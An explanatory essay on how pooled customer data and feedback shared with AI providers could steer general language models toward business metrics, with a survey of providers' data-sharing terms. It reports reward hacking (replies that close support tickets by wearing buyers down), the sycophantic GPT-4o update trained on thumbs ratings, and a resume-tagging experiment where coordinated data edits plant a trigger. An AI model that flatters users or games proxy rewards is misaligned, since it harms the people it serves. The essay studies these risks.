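# Training general AI models on pooled customer data and feedback

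## How customer data can change a general model

AI providers such as OpenAI sell access to their models through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. Some providers let customers share this text, along with ratings and test results, and may train later models on the shared data. Most of a provider's customers use the same general model, so one customer's data can in principle change the responses all the others get.

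An online shop that runs its support chat on an OpenAI model can choose in its account settings to share its prompts and the model's replies with OpenAI. OpenAI will use them to "inform future evaluation and training of models", according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. In return, if the account qualifies, the shop gets up to 250,000 free tokens a day on the larger models (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but it may train on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

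The shop's chats are now part of a pool, the combined data that many customers have shared with one provider. Little is known outside OpenAI about what it does with the pool, and no published experiment isolates the effect of opted-in API data on a general model. The evidence below comes from OpenAI's own accounts of its training, feedback from ChatGPT users, laboratory work on a small model, and a 2022 paper that used prompts from API customers.

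### The stages of training

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, but predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from answering a question well.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely. The answers OpenAI uses come from people or existing models, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

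In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses to a prompt rather than learning from supplied answers. A reward signal scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines many such signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. It says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting behavior.

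A small amount of data can change a model substantially in these later stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using three datasets of 13,000 to 33,000 prompts each. The extra training took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining. Yet human judges preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

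### Four uses of one conversation

Suppose a buyer writes to the shop's support chat that a blender's lid cracked after forty days, and asks for a refund. The shop's instructions to the model give a thirty-day return window. The model's reply contains an apology, an explanation of the window and a voucher for a new lid. The buyer types "ok, thanks" and leaves. The shop's ticketing software marks the ticket as resolved, with no refund and no human agent. That mark is an outcome label, a record of what happened after an output. The share of tickets that end this way is a business metric, a number the shop uses to manage its business.

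OpenAI could use this conversation as a practice prompt. It would keep the shop's instructions and the buyer's complaint, discard the old reply, and have a new model generate fresh replies, which a separate reward signal would score. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in roughly this way. For reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models. They took at most 200 prompts per user and none from customers' live products. About 40 paid contractors, rather than the customers, wrote the example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The score came from a reward model, a second model trained to predict those rankings.

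The choice of questions still influences how the model behaves. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the customers' prompts, while public research datasets lean toward classification and short factual answers. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of these public datasets instead, their contractors preferred InstructGPT in nearly four comparisons out of five. Part of that gap must come from the contractors' rankings, which were used to train only InstructGPT. A pool full of support chats would therefore tend to produce a model that is good at support chats, but the choice of questions alone would not make it good at avoiding refunds.

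Another use is imitation: the provider keeps the old reply and fine-tunes on it, so that a voucher becomes a likelier answer to a cracked lid. Imitating everything in the pool would probably change little, since the provider's own models wrote those replies to begin with. The pressure comes from filtering. Suppose only resolved tickets make it into the training set. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that fine-tuning only on the outputs that pass a filter moves a model in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward. The proof starts from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, which averages the following quantity over the model's outputs *y* to a prompt *x*:

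R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces *y*, the term with ∇ is the adjustment to the model that would raise this probability fastest, and R is the reward. A rejected output with R = 0 adds nothing to the average, while a kept output with R = 1 adds the same adjustment that supervised fine-tuning would make on it. Customer traffic comes from earlier models, so the proof adds a correction for how likely the current model was to produce those outputs. A company that keeps only resolved tickets is therefore, in effect, using a reward function that gives 1 to resolved tickets and 0 to the rest.

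Corrêa and colleagues tested the mechanism on planning puzzles with Qwen3 4B, a small open model. After five rounds of fine-tuning on its own correct solutions, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as before in two domains and five times as many in another. A program checked every solution, but support tickets have no such checker. They also warn, on theoretical grounds, that a hidden reward of this kind could clash with a model's safety training, but the puzzles did not test this.

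The provider could also use the resolved mark directly as a reward signal. It would train a reward model on many labeled conversations to predict which replies lead to closed tickets, then train the general model to raise that prediction. Of the four uses, this one can push the model hardest toward a business metric, because training can favor replies that no shop has ever seen. It is also the most open to reward hacking, or raising the score in a way its designers did not intend. A ticket gets the same mark whether the buyer's problem went away or the buyer gave up, so a reply that politely wears people down can score as well as one that helps.

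OpenAI has trained on consumer feedback in this way. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI judged that the ratings had probably contributed. Doing the same with the shop's tickets would take an extra step, because the box the owner ticked covers inputs and outputs, while the resolved mark is stored in the shop's own software. OpenAI would have to guess the outcome from the buyer's "ok, thanks" or receive it through another channel.

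The remaining use is evaluation, in which conversations help decide which model is released. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, deleting the last reply, having a candidate model write a new one, and counting how often something goes wrong. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. The predicted rates for 20 kinds of bad behavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI uses the results in its release decisions.

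Replaying the blender conversation doesn't change the model. It can only favor one finished candidate over another, depending on what the testers count. OpenAI counted behaviors such as lying about tool use, which if anything works against optimizing for a metric. If it had counted closed tickets, the candidate that closed more of them would have had a better chance of release. A/B tests, in which users randomly get one of two versions, are closer to that case because OpenAI uses them to compare thumbs ratings and usage patterns. Good results in these tests persuaded it to launch the April 2025 update despite the doubts of some of its expert testers.

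### Measurable goals and instructions

These mechanisms matter because of a worry that predates the free tokens. Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will widen the advantage that easily measured goals already have over other goals. In his example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice cannot use trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

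People get around the difficulty with proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they want. A proxy works as long as it tracks the real goal, and Christiano expects strong optimization to make the two diverge. He predicts that companies that create value "as measured by profit" would end up mostly manipulating their customers. People would fix the proxies for a time, until the system became too complex for human reasoning to correct. In the shop, the ticket closes in four minutes, but whether the buyer got a fair deal might show up a year later in where they buy their next blender, and nobody will connect that purchase to the chat.

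Christiano was writing about whole societies, and his argument assumes that people fail to solve intent alignment, roughly the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the comments under the post, he said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Pooled customer data could have a much smaller effect, making a shared model lean somewhat toward closing tickets, and this could happen even if intent alignment mostly works.

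*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a good response on the same forum, reads the argument as being about special-purpose AI, which differs from a general model. A program trained only to rank posts by clicks has that goal built in, whereas a general model gets its goal from whoever is instructing it at the time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows the model to pursue only goals that follow from the instructions of OpenAI, the developer and the user, with the earlier in that list overriding the later. It expressly forbids the model from adopting revenue for OpenAI, or for any other provider of language models, as a further goal. A store may still instruct the model to steer shoppers toward the store's own products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit,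 and not for revenue or for time on site that does users no good. On this view, the store's metric is in the store's instructions, so it doesn't carry over when the same model serves a hospital.

When a provider trains a general model on pooled customer data, the label often reflects a business metric that the instructions never mention. Suppose a shop gives the model a return policy and counts the tickets it closes, but never tells it to close tickets. If the provider trains on that count, the model is rewarded for a way of replying that no instruction in the record explains. This can become the model's default and carry over to customers who never asked for it. One shop's influence would disappear in the pooled data. But a coding tool that counts accepted suggestions and a language app that counts returning users may reward some of the same things as the shop does, perhaps a confident tone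 or a reluctance to deliver bad news. The effects of whatever the labels have in common can then add up, while the differences between customers average out.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI noted a mild form of this problem early on. They wrote that training on customers' prompts implicitly aligns a model with what customers find valuable, and that a customer may want to maximize the time people spend on its platform even if those people don't want that. OpenAI also concedes that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with the *Model Spec*, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. A provider can guard against the problem by rewarding a reply only for doing what the customer's instructions asked, or by leaving outcome labels out of training. Whether the effect occurs depends on such choices, and the mechanism alone does not determine how strong it would be.

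### Private copies and the shared model

A shop that wants a model for closing tickets can get one more directly by paying to fine-tune a private copy on its own best conversations. It can optimize that copy for the metric as heavily as it likes without affecting other customers. OpenAI promises on its enterprise privacy page that custom models belong to the customer alone. According to a clause from that page, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI never uses them to train other models.

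The promise covers the shop's private copy of the model, but not the examples used to train it if the shop chooses to share them. A second checkbox in the settings, also unticked by default, lets the shop share its fine-tuning and evaluation data with OpenAI. If the owner ticks it, the model stays private but the data goes into the pool, including the chats the shop selected as examples of good support.

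Pooling many small customer signals may push general models toward business metrics such as acceptance, engagement or sales, because signals too faint to matter individually often point the same way and add up. Skeptics would say that pooled data has little effect, since customers want different things and the provider's other training signals outweigh theirs. Others would accept that the data has influence and welcome it, arguing that people who use a model for real work judge its usefulness better than raters paid to imagine being those users.

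## What customers share and what they get in return

OpenAI trained on its API customers' prompts before it paid anyone for them. The people whose Playground prompts it used to train InstructGPT received only a notice. According to Ouyang and colleagues, whenever these people used an InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI notified them that it could train further models on their data.

OpenAI initially had too few suitable prompts because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Before customers' traffic influenced the training data, contractors wrote prompts for the first InstructGPT models, basing some on the uses people had described when they applied for the API's waitlist.

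The terms have changed several times since then. Most of what follows comes from providers' own terms, help pages and notices. These show what a provider is allowed to do with customer data, but not whether it trained a particular model on the data or whether the data changed how a model behaves.

### From a notice to free tokens

Until March 1, 2023, OpenAI's API customers had to opt out to keep their data out of training. Gizmodo (2023) reported OpenAI as saying that data it received before that date "may have been used for improvement" unless the customer had opted out. OpenAI reversed the default that day, when it also launched its ChatGPT API, and it still says that it has not trained on API data since then unless the customer opts in. TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models* describes the change as a response to criticism from developers and users.

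OpenAI had a stricter rule for fine-tuning data. It used this data only to customize the model of the customer who had uploaded it, according to *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users* (McKay, 2023). The second checkbox in the shop's settings now allows an exception.

The new default left OpenAI with only the API data that customers volunteered, and in December 2024 it began offering free tokens in exchange. Organizations that shared their prompts and the model's replies could get up to 1 million free tokens a day on the larger models and 10 million on the smaller ones. OpenAI first planned to end the offer on February 28, 2025, then extended it to April 30. OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* replaced the end date with a promise of 30 days' notice. It also set lower daily limits, 250,000 tokens on the larger models and 2.5 million on the smaller ones, for accounts in usage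 tiers 1 and 2, which have spent less.

The offer was still running in the summer of 2026. In the developer thread *Complimentary Tokens Being Charged (Again)* (2026), a customer complained about wrongly billed tokens in July but also found that the billing record listed OpenAI as the payer for some requests to new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's help page still described the offer in early September, and the company does not appear to have announced its end since.

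It could still shrink without any notice, because the free tokens work only on listed models. The September list had 17 large models, and OpenAI's retirement schedule leaves five of them in service by mid-January 2027. The list had no GPT-6 models, which OpenAI now recommends as replacements for many of the older ones. OpenAI may simply add them. It did so with the GPT-5.6 family, as customers found in the thread *Are GPT 5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna enrolled for complimentary daily tokens?*

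### OpenAI's three channels

An OpenAI customer can share feedback from the Playground, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or ordinary inputs and outputs. Each has its own setting, which is off until an owner of the organization turns it on for all projects or only some. OpenAI says it will use the data to train and evaluate future models, "identify usage patterns" and "measure model quality". It doesn't limit any type of data to one of these uses, so a shared support chat might be used to train a model, to test one, or only to count what people use the API for.

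The Playground setting adds a thumbs-down button to the model's responses. A member of the organization who clicks it can send OpenAI a comment along with the conversation so far, including any uploaded files. OpenAI offers nothing in return. Unlike most shared traffic, this feedback includes an explicit judgment of the output. But the judgment comes from a developer trying out the model, since the end users of the developer's product don't see the Playground. The help page also doesn't mention a thumbs-up button.

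OpenAI could learn much more about what a customer wants from evaluation and fine-tuning data. An evaluation is a customer's own test of a model, and it often includes a grader, a program or model that scores the outputs. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader's score is the reward used to train the customer's private copy of the model. Suppose the shop wrote a grader that gave a high score to any reply that closed a ticket without a refund. If it shared the whole job, OpenAI would get the shop's chats along with its definition of success, which is closer to a business metric than anything else customers can share.

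According to its help page, OpenAI gives customers who share evaluations up to seven free runs a week. Customers who share data from reinforcement fine-tuning pay a discounted rate to use the resulting model.

Both benefits have lost most of their value since mid-2026, because OpenAI is closing the products they apply to. It announced the end of its evaluation platform on June 3, made existing evaluations read-only on October 31, and scheduled the shutdown for November 30, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The free weekly runs have presumably ended too. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new users on May 7 and to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on July 2. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027, and use their finished models until OpenAI retires the general models they are built on.

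The discount may no longer apply to any model. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned version of o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026. A shop that has never fine-tuned a model with OpenAI can no longer get the private copy described earlier. The most direct way for customers' own success criteria to reach OpenAI is therefore closing, at least in its self-serve form.

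That leaves inputs and outputs as the main channel. Once the owner turns on sharing, OpenAI receives all the traffic from the chosen projects. Accounts that qualify get the free tokens automatically, but OpenAI doesn't publish the criteria. The customer also needs a positive balance, and the offer doesn't cover fine-tuned models, evaluations or tool use. The daily count restarts at midnight UTC. In OpenAI's example, a customer who has used 975,000 of its million free tokens and then sends a 30,000-token request pays for the whole request.

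OpenAI pays by the token here, regardless of whether the buyer left the chat satisfied or angry, and the shop doesn't have to report which. OpenAI also asks customers to leave out sensitive, confidential and proprietary information, and has them confirm that they have permission to share the rest. The shop's owner decides this on behalf of every buyer who writes to the support chat.

Organizations on OpenAI's Enterprise plan cannot share inputs and outputs. Accounts with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the customer's traffic, cannot use any of the three channels. These exclusions probably skew the pool toward smaller customers with less sensitive work. Anyone who has opted in can opt out at any time, but OpenAI does not promise on its help page to remove data it has already received.

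### Other providers' terms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for a narrower kind of data. According to *About the Development Partner Program*, customers share only sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, that run through Anthropic's own API. An administrator enrolls the whole organization, and Anthropic informs every member. The document mentions no payment. A customer can leave at any time, but Anthropic keeps the sessions it already has for up to two years.

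A coding session can reveal more about outcomes than a support chat. A Claude Code transcript includes the developer's next request and often test results, so it may show whether the code worked.

Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes asks users to rate how the session is going, and may then ask for permission to upload the transcript. Neither the ratings nor those transcripts can be used to train Anthropic's models, according to its *Data usage*. But Anthropic may use reports that users send with a separate feedback command to improve its products, and it keeps the transcripts from those reports for five years.

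Google makes data sharing a condition of free use of the Gemini API. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in force since March 23, 2026, Google may use prompts and responses from the unpaid tier to improve its products and machine learning technologies. Human reviewers may read and annotate this data after Google has disconnected it from the developer's account. Developers on the unpaid tier can opt out only by attaching an active billing account.

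Leaving Google's pool can be cheap. Until the end of 2026, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for standard use of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who sends a million tokens and gets 200,000 back would pay $1.50 to keep Google from using that data to improve its products. A business with a live product would probably pay, but a student or someone testing an idea might not. Google says the free tier is for developers and small projects, and it reserves its most advanced models for paying customers.

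Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid tier's data protection even when they pay nothing. Any developer who offers an app to users in those places must use the paid tier.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, made the most generous offer in cash terms and attached the strictest condition. xAI's *Free Credits Program*, which survives in a copy on a mirror site, promised $150 of API credit a month to teams that shared their requests. A team had to have spent at least $5 beforehand, and teams based in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom could not join. Once a team had opted in, it could not opt out. A company could limit the commitment by setting up separate teams and enrolling only some of them.

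The offer has probably ended, though the evidence is thin. By April 2026, the menu on the site that hosts xAI's *FAQ* listed no credit or data-sharing program. In June, Yangmao AI's *Grok API free credits*, a third-party tracker, advised readers to treat the program as over unless their account still showed it. A November 2025 copy of xAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* said that the company deletes request data after 30 days and does not train on customer data "without notice". It is unclear what happened to the teams that had joined on terms that barred them from leaving.

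GitHub collects customer data by default, whereas OpenAI offers payment for it. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used data from Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as developers work, to train its models unless users opt out. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, this data includes individual users' inputs, outputs, code snippets and surrounding context. The policy covers the Free plan and the paid Pro and Pro+ plans, but not Business or Enterprise. Users who had already opted out of an earlier data-collection setting remain opted out.

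When a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, the code that goes into the prompt can become training data, though GitHub does not train on the stored repository itself. GitHub may also share the data with affiliates, such as its parent company, Microsoft, for AI development, but each user's opt-out still applies. The data may therefore be used to train models other than Copilot's, although GitHub rules out giving it to outside model providers for their own training.

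| Program | Shared data | Payment | Exclusions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Playground feedback | Thumbs-down, comment, conversation so far | None | Zero data retention accounts | Any time |
| OpenAI: evaluation and fine-tuning data | Evaluations, fine-tuning data | 7 free evaluation runs a week; discounted use of models from reinforcement fine-tuning (underlying products closing) | Zero data retention accounts; newcomers to fine-tuning | Any time |
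| OpenAI: inputs and outputs | All traffic from chosen projects | Up to 1 million free tokens a day on large models and 10 million on small ones; 250,000 and 2.5 million at tiers 1–2 | Enterprise and zero data retention accounts; some accounts can share but get no free tokens | Any time |
| Anthropic: Development Partner Program | Claude Code sessions | None mentioned | Zero data retention accounts; users of Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex | Any time; earlier data kept up to two years |
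| Google: unpaid Gemini API | Prompts and responses | Free use within limits | Paying customers; developers in the EEA, Switzerland and UK | By switching to the paid tier |
| xAI: free credits (probably ended) | API requests | $150 of credit a month | Teams in the EEA and UK; teams with under $5 of past spending | None |
| GitHub: Copilot | Inputs, outputs, code snippets, context | None | Business and Enterprise plans | Any time, for future data |

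### How large the pool could be

OpenAI has not published how many organizations share their traffic or how much text they supply. As a rough illustration, if 10,000 organizations at the higher tiers each used the free-token offer's full 11 million tokens every day, they would supply 110 billion tokens a day. If all of them were at the lower tiers, the total would be 27.5 billion.

OpenAI's *Tokens of Appreciation Program 2026* (2026) gives API customers awards based on the total number of tokens they have used. The lowest award starts at 100 billion tokens and the highest at 10 trillion. Together, the imagined 10,000 organizations would reach the lowest threshold within a day and the highest in about three months.

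The true volume could be well above or below this. Most customers probably don't use all their free tokens every day, but the free allowance doesn't cap what they share, because OpenAI also receives the traffic that an enrolled project pays for. One large customer could contribute more than hundreds of small ones.

Much of the text would also be repeated. When a buyer sends a fifth message to the support chat, the shop's software typically resends the return policy and the first four messages to the model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. If OpenAI applied that rule to a shop whose requests all start with the same instructions, it could discard most of the shop's traffic.

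The old limit of 200 prompts per user would cut the volume further. If an average request and its reply come to 1,000 tokens, the 110 billion tokens would be 110 million requests a day. With a limit of 200 per organization, OpenAI would keep at most 2 million requests in total, however long the program ran. OpenAI has not said whether it still uses such a limit. Applying the same limit to every customer would also stop the heaviest users from dominating the pool.

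Even so, OpenAI would have plenty of prompts. On the same assumption, one organization that used its full allowance would send 11,000 requests a day, so three such organizations would send more in a day than the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders can learn little about how providers use this data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored major AI developers on how much they disclose and added new indicators for usage data, meaning data from people's use of a developer's products. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index had changed its questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the drop doesn't show that each developer became more secretive. But training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies that sell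 mainly to other businesses scored above the average.

The index gives a developer one point for naming the five largest sources of usage data it trains on, and another for explaining how it tells users about this use of their data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI zero on both. xAI's privacy policy allows it to use conversations and thumbs ratings to "develop and improve" its service, but the assessors judged that this did not directly address either criterion.

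A developer could get full marks on these two indicators by naming its chatbot and its API as sources and linking to the notice that users see. It would not have to answer the main question of how it used the conversations in training and how much weight they had.

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. A summary can show that customer conversations were among the sources, but it doesn't have to describe what the developer used them to train the model to do.

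## The case that small signals add up

Outsiders cannot see how much weight a provider gives to customer data, so the argument that this data pushes general models toward business metrics has to start from what customers want and how training works. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. Customers use the model for different tasks, but nearly all of them want outputs that people accept, that please users and that close the ticket. (Contested: some customers want the opposite, and the size of the shared taste is unknown.)
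2. When a provider pools their data, the differences between customers cancel and the shared taste remains. (Contested: this depends on who is in the pool and how the provider combines the data.)
3. The provider rewards the general model for satisfying that taste. (Contested: the terms allow it, but the known case, OpenAI's GPT-4o update, used ratings from ChatGPT users.)
4. Training shifts a model toward whatever tends to come with higher reward, even if the link is faint. (Proved for light training of an idealized kind.)
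5. The shift carries over to customers who never shared any data. (Contested: experiments point both ways.)
6. The provider's other rewards do not cancel the shift. (Contested: this depends on weights that providers keep private.)

If all six hold, the general model drifts toward business metrics without anyone having asked for it.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. The first three premises are based on Christiano's claim that easily measured goals win out over other goals. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI accepted that training on customers' prompts teaches a model what customers value. Williams and Carroll (2024) warn against using user feedback as a target for reinforcement learning in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which used simulated users. The mathematics comes from a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback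 (RLHF), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which explains flattery rather than sales. None of these researchers studied opted-in API data.

### From reward to behavior

Take a behavior such as a confident tone, and let b be 1 for a response that has it and 0 for a response that lacks it. The provider trains on a total reward R:

R = R₀ + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

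R₀ covers everything the provider would reward anyway, such as correctness and safety. Each r is one customer's reward, perhaps 1 for a closed ticket and 0 for an open one. Each w is the weight the provider gives that customer.

Shapira and colleagues analyze training that raises the reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βR), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger β means harder optimization. When β is small, e^(βR) is close to 1 + βR, and the new average of b is

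(E[b] + β E[bR]) / (1 + β E[R]) ≈ E[b] + β (E[bR] − E[b] E[R])

E stands for an average over the original model's responses. The last bracket is the definition of the covariance of b and R, so

change in b ≈ β Cov(b, R)

The covariance is positive if confident responses tend to earn more reward than other responses. The covariance of b with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the parts, which gives

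change in b ≈ β [Cov(b, R₀) + w₁ Cov(b, r₁) + … + wₙ Cov(b, rₙ)]

Each customer's data influences training, and even a very small influence counts. If a shop's closed tickets very slightly favor confident answers, they still shift the combined training signal very slightly.

For a yes-or-no behavior, the covariance with reward equals the share of responses that have the behavior, times the share that lack it, times the gap in average reward between the two groups. Given the same gap, a habit found in half of the model's responses therefore moves about 25 times as far as one found in 1 percent. Light training on pooled data would mostly strengthen or weaken existing habits and seldom create new ones.

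Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change, using factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several new responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more responses, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The experiment used no customer data and selected among finished responses instead of retraining a model, but it supports the premise that even an unintended bias in the reward gets amplified.

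The approximation breaks down under heavy optimization. When β is large, e^(βR) gives far more weight to rare responses with extreme rewards, and a few of these can reverse the direction the covariance predicts. Customer rewards that look harmless on average could then do harm because of these rare responses, or the other way around.

This result also does not establish the fifth premise. In the idealized setting, training adjusts the model's responses to each prompt separately, so rewarding confidence in the shop's chats would not affect its responses in a hospital's chats. A real model uses the same parameters for both, so a habit could spread from one to the other, but the derivation gives no estimate of how far.

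### What more customers change

Now split each customer's covariance into a part c that all customers share and a part e that differs from one customer to the next:

Cov(b, rᵢ) = c + eᵢ

Suppose the individual parts are independent of each other, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of s. If the provider gives the whole pool a weight of W and divides it equally among n customers, the pool's total push is

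W × c + W × (average of the e's)

The average of the e's has a standard deviation of s/√n, known as its standard error. With the total weight W fixed, adding customers shrinks this error but leaves the common push W × c unchanged, so the common signal becomes easier to distinguish from the noise.

Let s = 1 and c = 0.02, so the shared taste is a fiftieth of the typical difference between customers. The table assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and the pool has a weight of 0.1.

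| Customers | Standard error | Common effect, in standard errors | Chance that the pool favors the behavior | Common push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 51% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 58% | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 98% | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 20 | nearly 100% | 0.002 |

One shop's data reveals almost nothing about the shared taste, and data from 100 shops indicates its direction little better than a coin toss would. With 10,000 shops, the signal is 2 standard errors in size, and with a million it is 20. Small pools can move a model further than large ones, but in a random direction. With 100 shops, the noise typically pushes the model by 0.01, five times as much as the shared taste does.

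Whether the common push matters depends on the pool's weight, W, and on the provider's other rewards. Suppose those rewards discourage misplaced confidence, with a covariance of −0.005. The pool can then overcome them only if W is above 0.25. At 0.1 it cannot, even with ten million customers.

A provider could unintentionally increase the weight of customer data in training. If it adds every labeled conversation at full weight, doubling the pool nearly doubles the pool's total weight, as long as the pool is a small part of the training data. Adding customers would then make the signal larger as well as less noisy.

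The cancellation relies on customers being independent, and often they aren't. Suppose 10,000 customers come from 100 industries, and everyone in an industry has the same peculiarities. The noise would be as large as with 100 customers, and the shared taste would drop from 2 standard errors to a fifth of one. Very large customers also keep the noise high. If one company had half of the pool's weight, the standard error could never fall below 0.5, however many others joined. An equal limit per customer, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would prevent this.

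The common part includes anything that sets the pool's members apart from everyone else, so it may not be something that all API customers want. If a hospital needs cautious answers but OpenAI's exclusions keep its traffic out of the pool, its preference is missing from the average.

A preference for agreement may well persist when feedback from many users is pooled. If each user prefers the reply that agrees with them, feedback from left-leaning and right-leaning users alike will teach the model to agree, even though their political opinions might cancel out. Shapira and colleagues make this point about ordinary rating data. They also offer an untested conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because a rater who has a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, but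 a customer who types "ok, thanks" is reacting to an answer to their own.

The result also depends on how the provider combines preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning, applied to people with different values, amounts to a voting rule called Borda count. Each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose nine shops slightly prefer a confident reply and one hospital badly needs a cautious one. Weighting each preference by how much the customer cares could favor the cautious reply. With only two options, Borda count is a majority vote, so the confident reply wins nine to one.

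That result undercuts the simple sum in the equations above, but it arguably helps the case that small signals add up, because a mild preference shared by most customers can outweigh a strong need that only a few have. A provider that trained a reward model to predict whether a ticket gets closed, without comparing replies, would get something closer to a plain average.

### Small groups that moved a shared model

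The customers in this calculation don't coordinate, but research on algorithmic collective action studies people who do, by agreeing on how to change the data they give a platform. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with a small language model trained to tag freelancers' resumes from a gig platform with up to ten IT skills each. Members of a simulated collective put an unusual dash after every 20 words of their resumes and changed the resumes' labels to a skill the collective had chosen. Fewer than 125 altered resumes, out of 25,000 in the training data, were enough to make the model give that label to other resumes with the dash.

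Changing the text alone was harder. It required altering about 10 percent of the resumes that already had the target label, or 1 to 5 percent of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the label among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. Hardt and colleagues stress that a single person has almost no lasting influence on a model trained on plentiful data, and that a small group gets its power from coordination.

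API customers are in a much weaker position than these freelancers. The dash worked because almost nothing else in the data contained it, and the theory predicts that a more common signal requires a larger group. Confident replies are very common, so a shared preference for them competes with all the other reasons a confident reply might be good or bad. The dash also affected only the resumes that contained it, while the worry about pooled data is that it will change the model's ordinary behavior.

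One of their findings does support the idea that small signals add up. In their theory, a collective competes with the strongest alternative signal in the data. When they weakened that alternative by replacing some of the labels with random ones, the text-only strategy became far better at controlling the model's top prediction. By analogy, pooled customers would have the most influence on traits that a provider's other rewards ignore. For example, a provider probably checks whether a reply is correct and safe, but may not check whether it mentions that a competitor sells the same blender for less.

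Poor coordination can cancel the advantage of a larger group. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the resume experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. In the worst cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to just under 60. A group that made up 0.25 percent of the data, with 10 percent of its members making mistakes, did better than a group twice as large with 40 percent making mistakes.

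API customers have no organizer. A defender of the case would reply that a shared metric has the same effect, since two shops that count closed tickets reward similar replies without knowing of each other. This is plausible but untested. The closest theory is in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), which studies separate groups that have overlapping aims but differ in size and strategy. It also covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than models that write replies.

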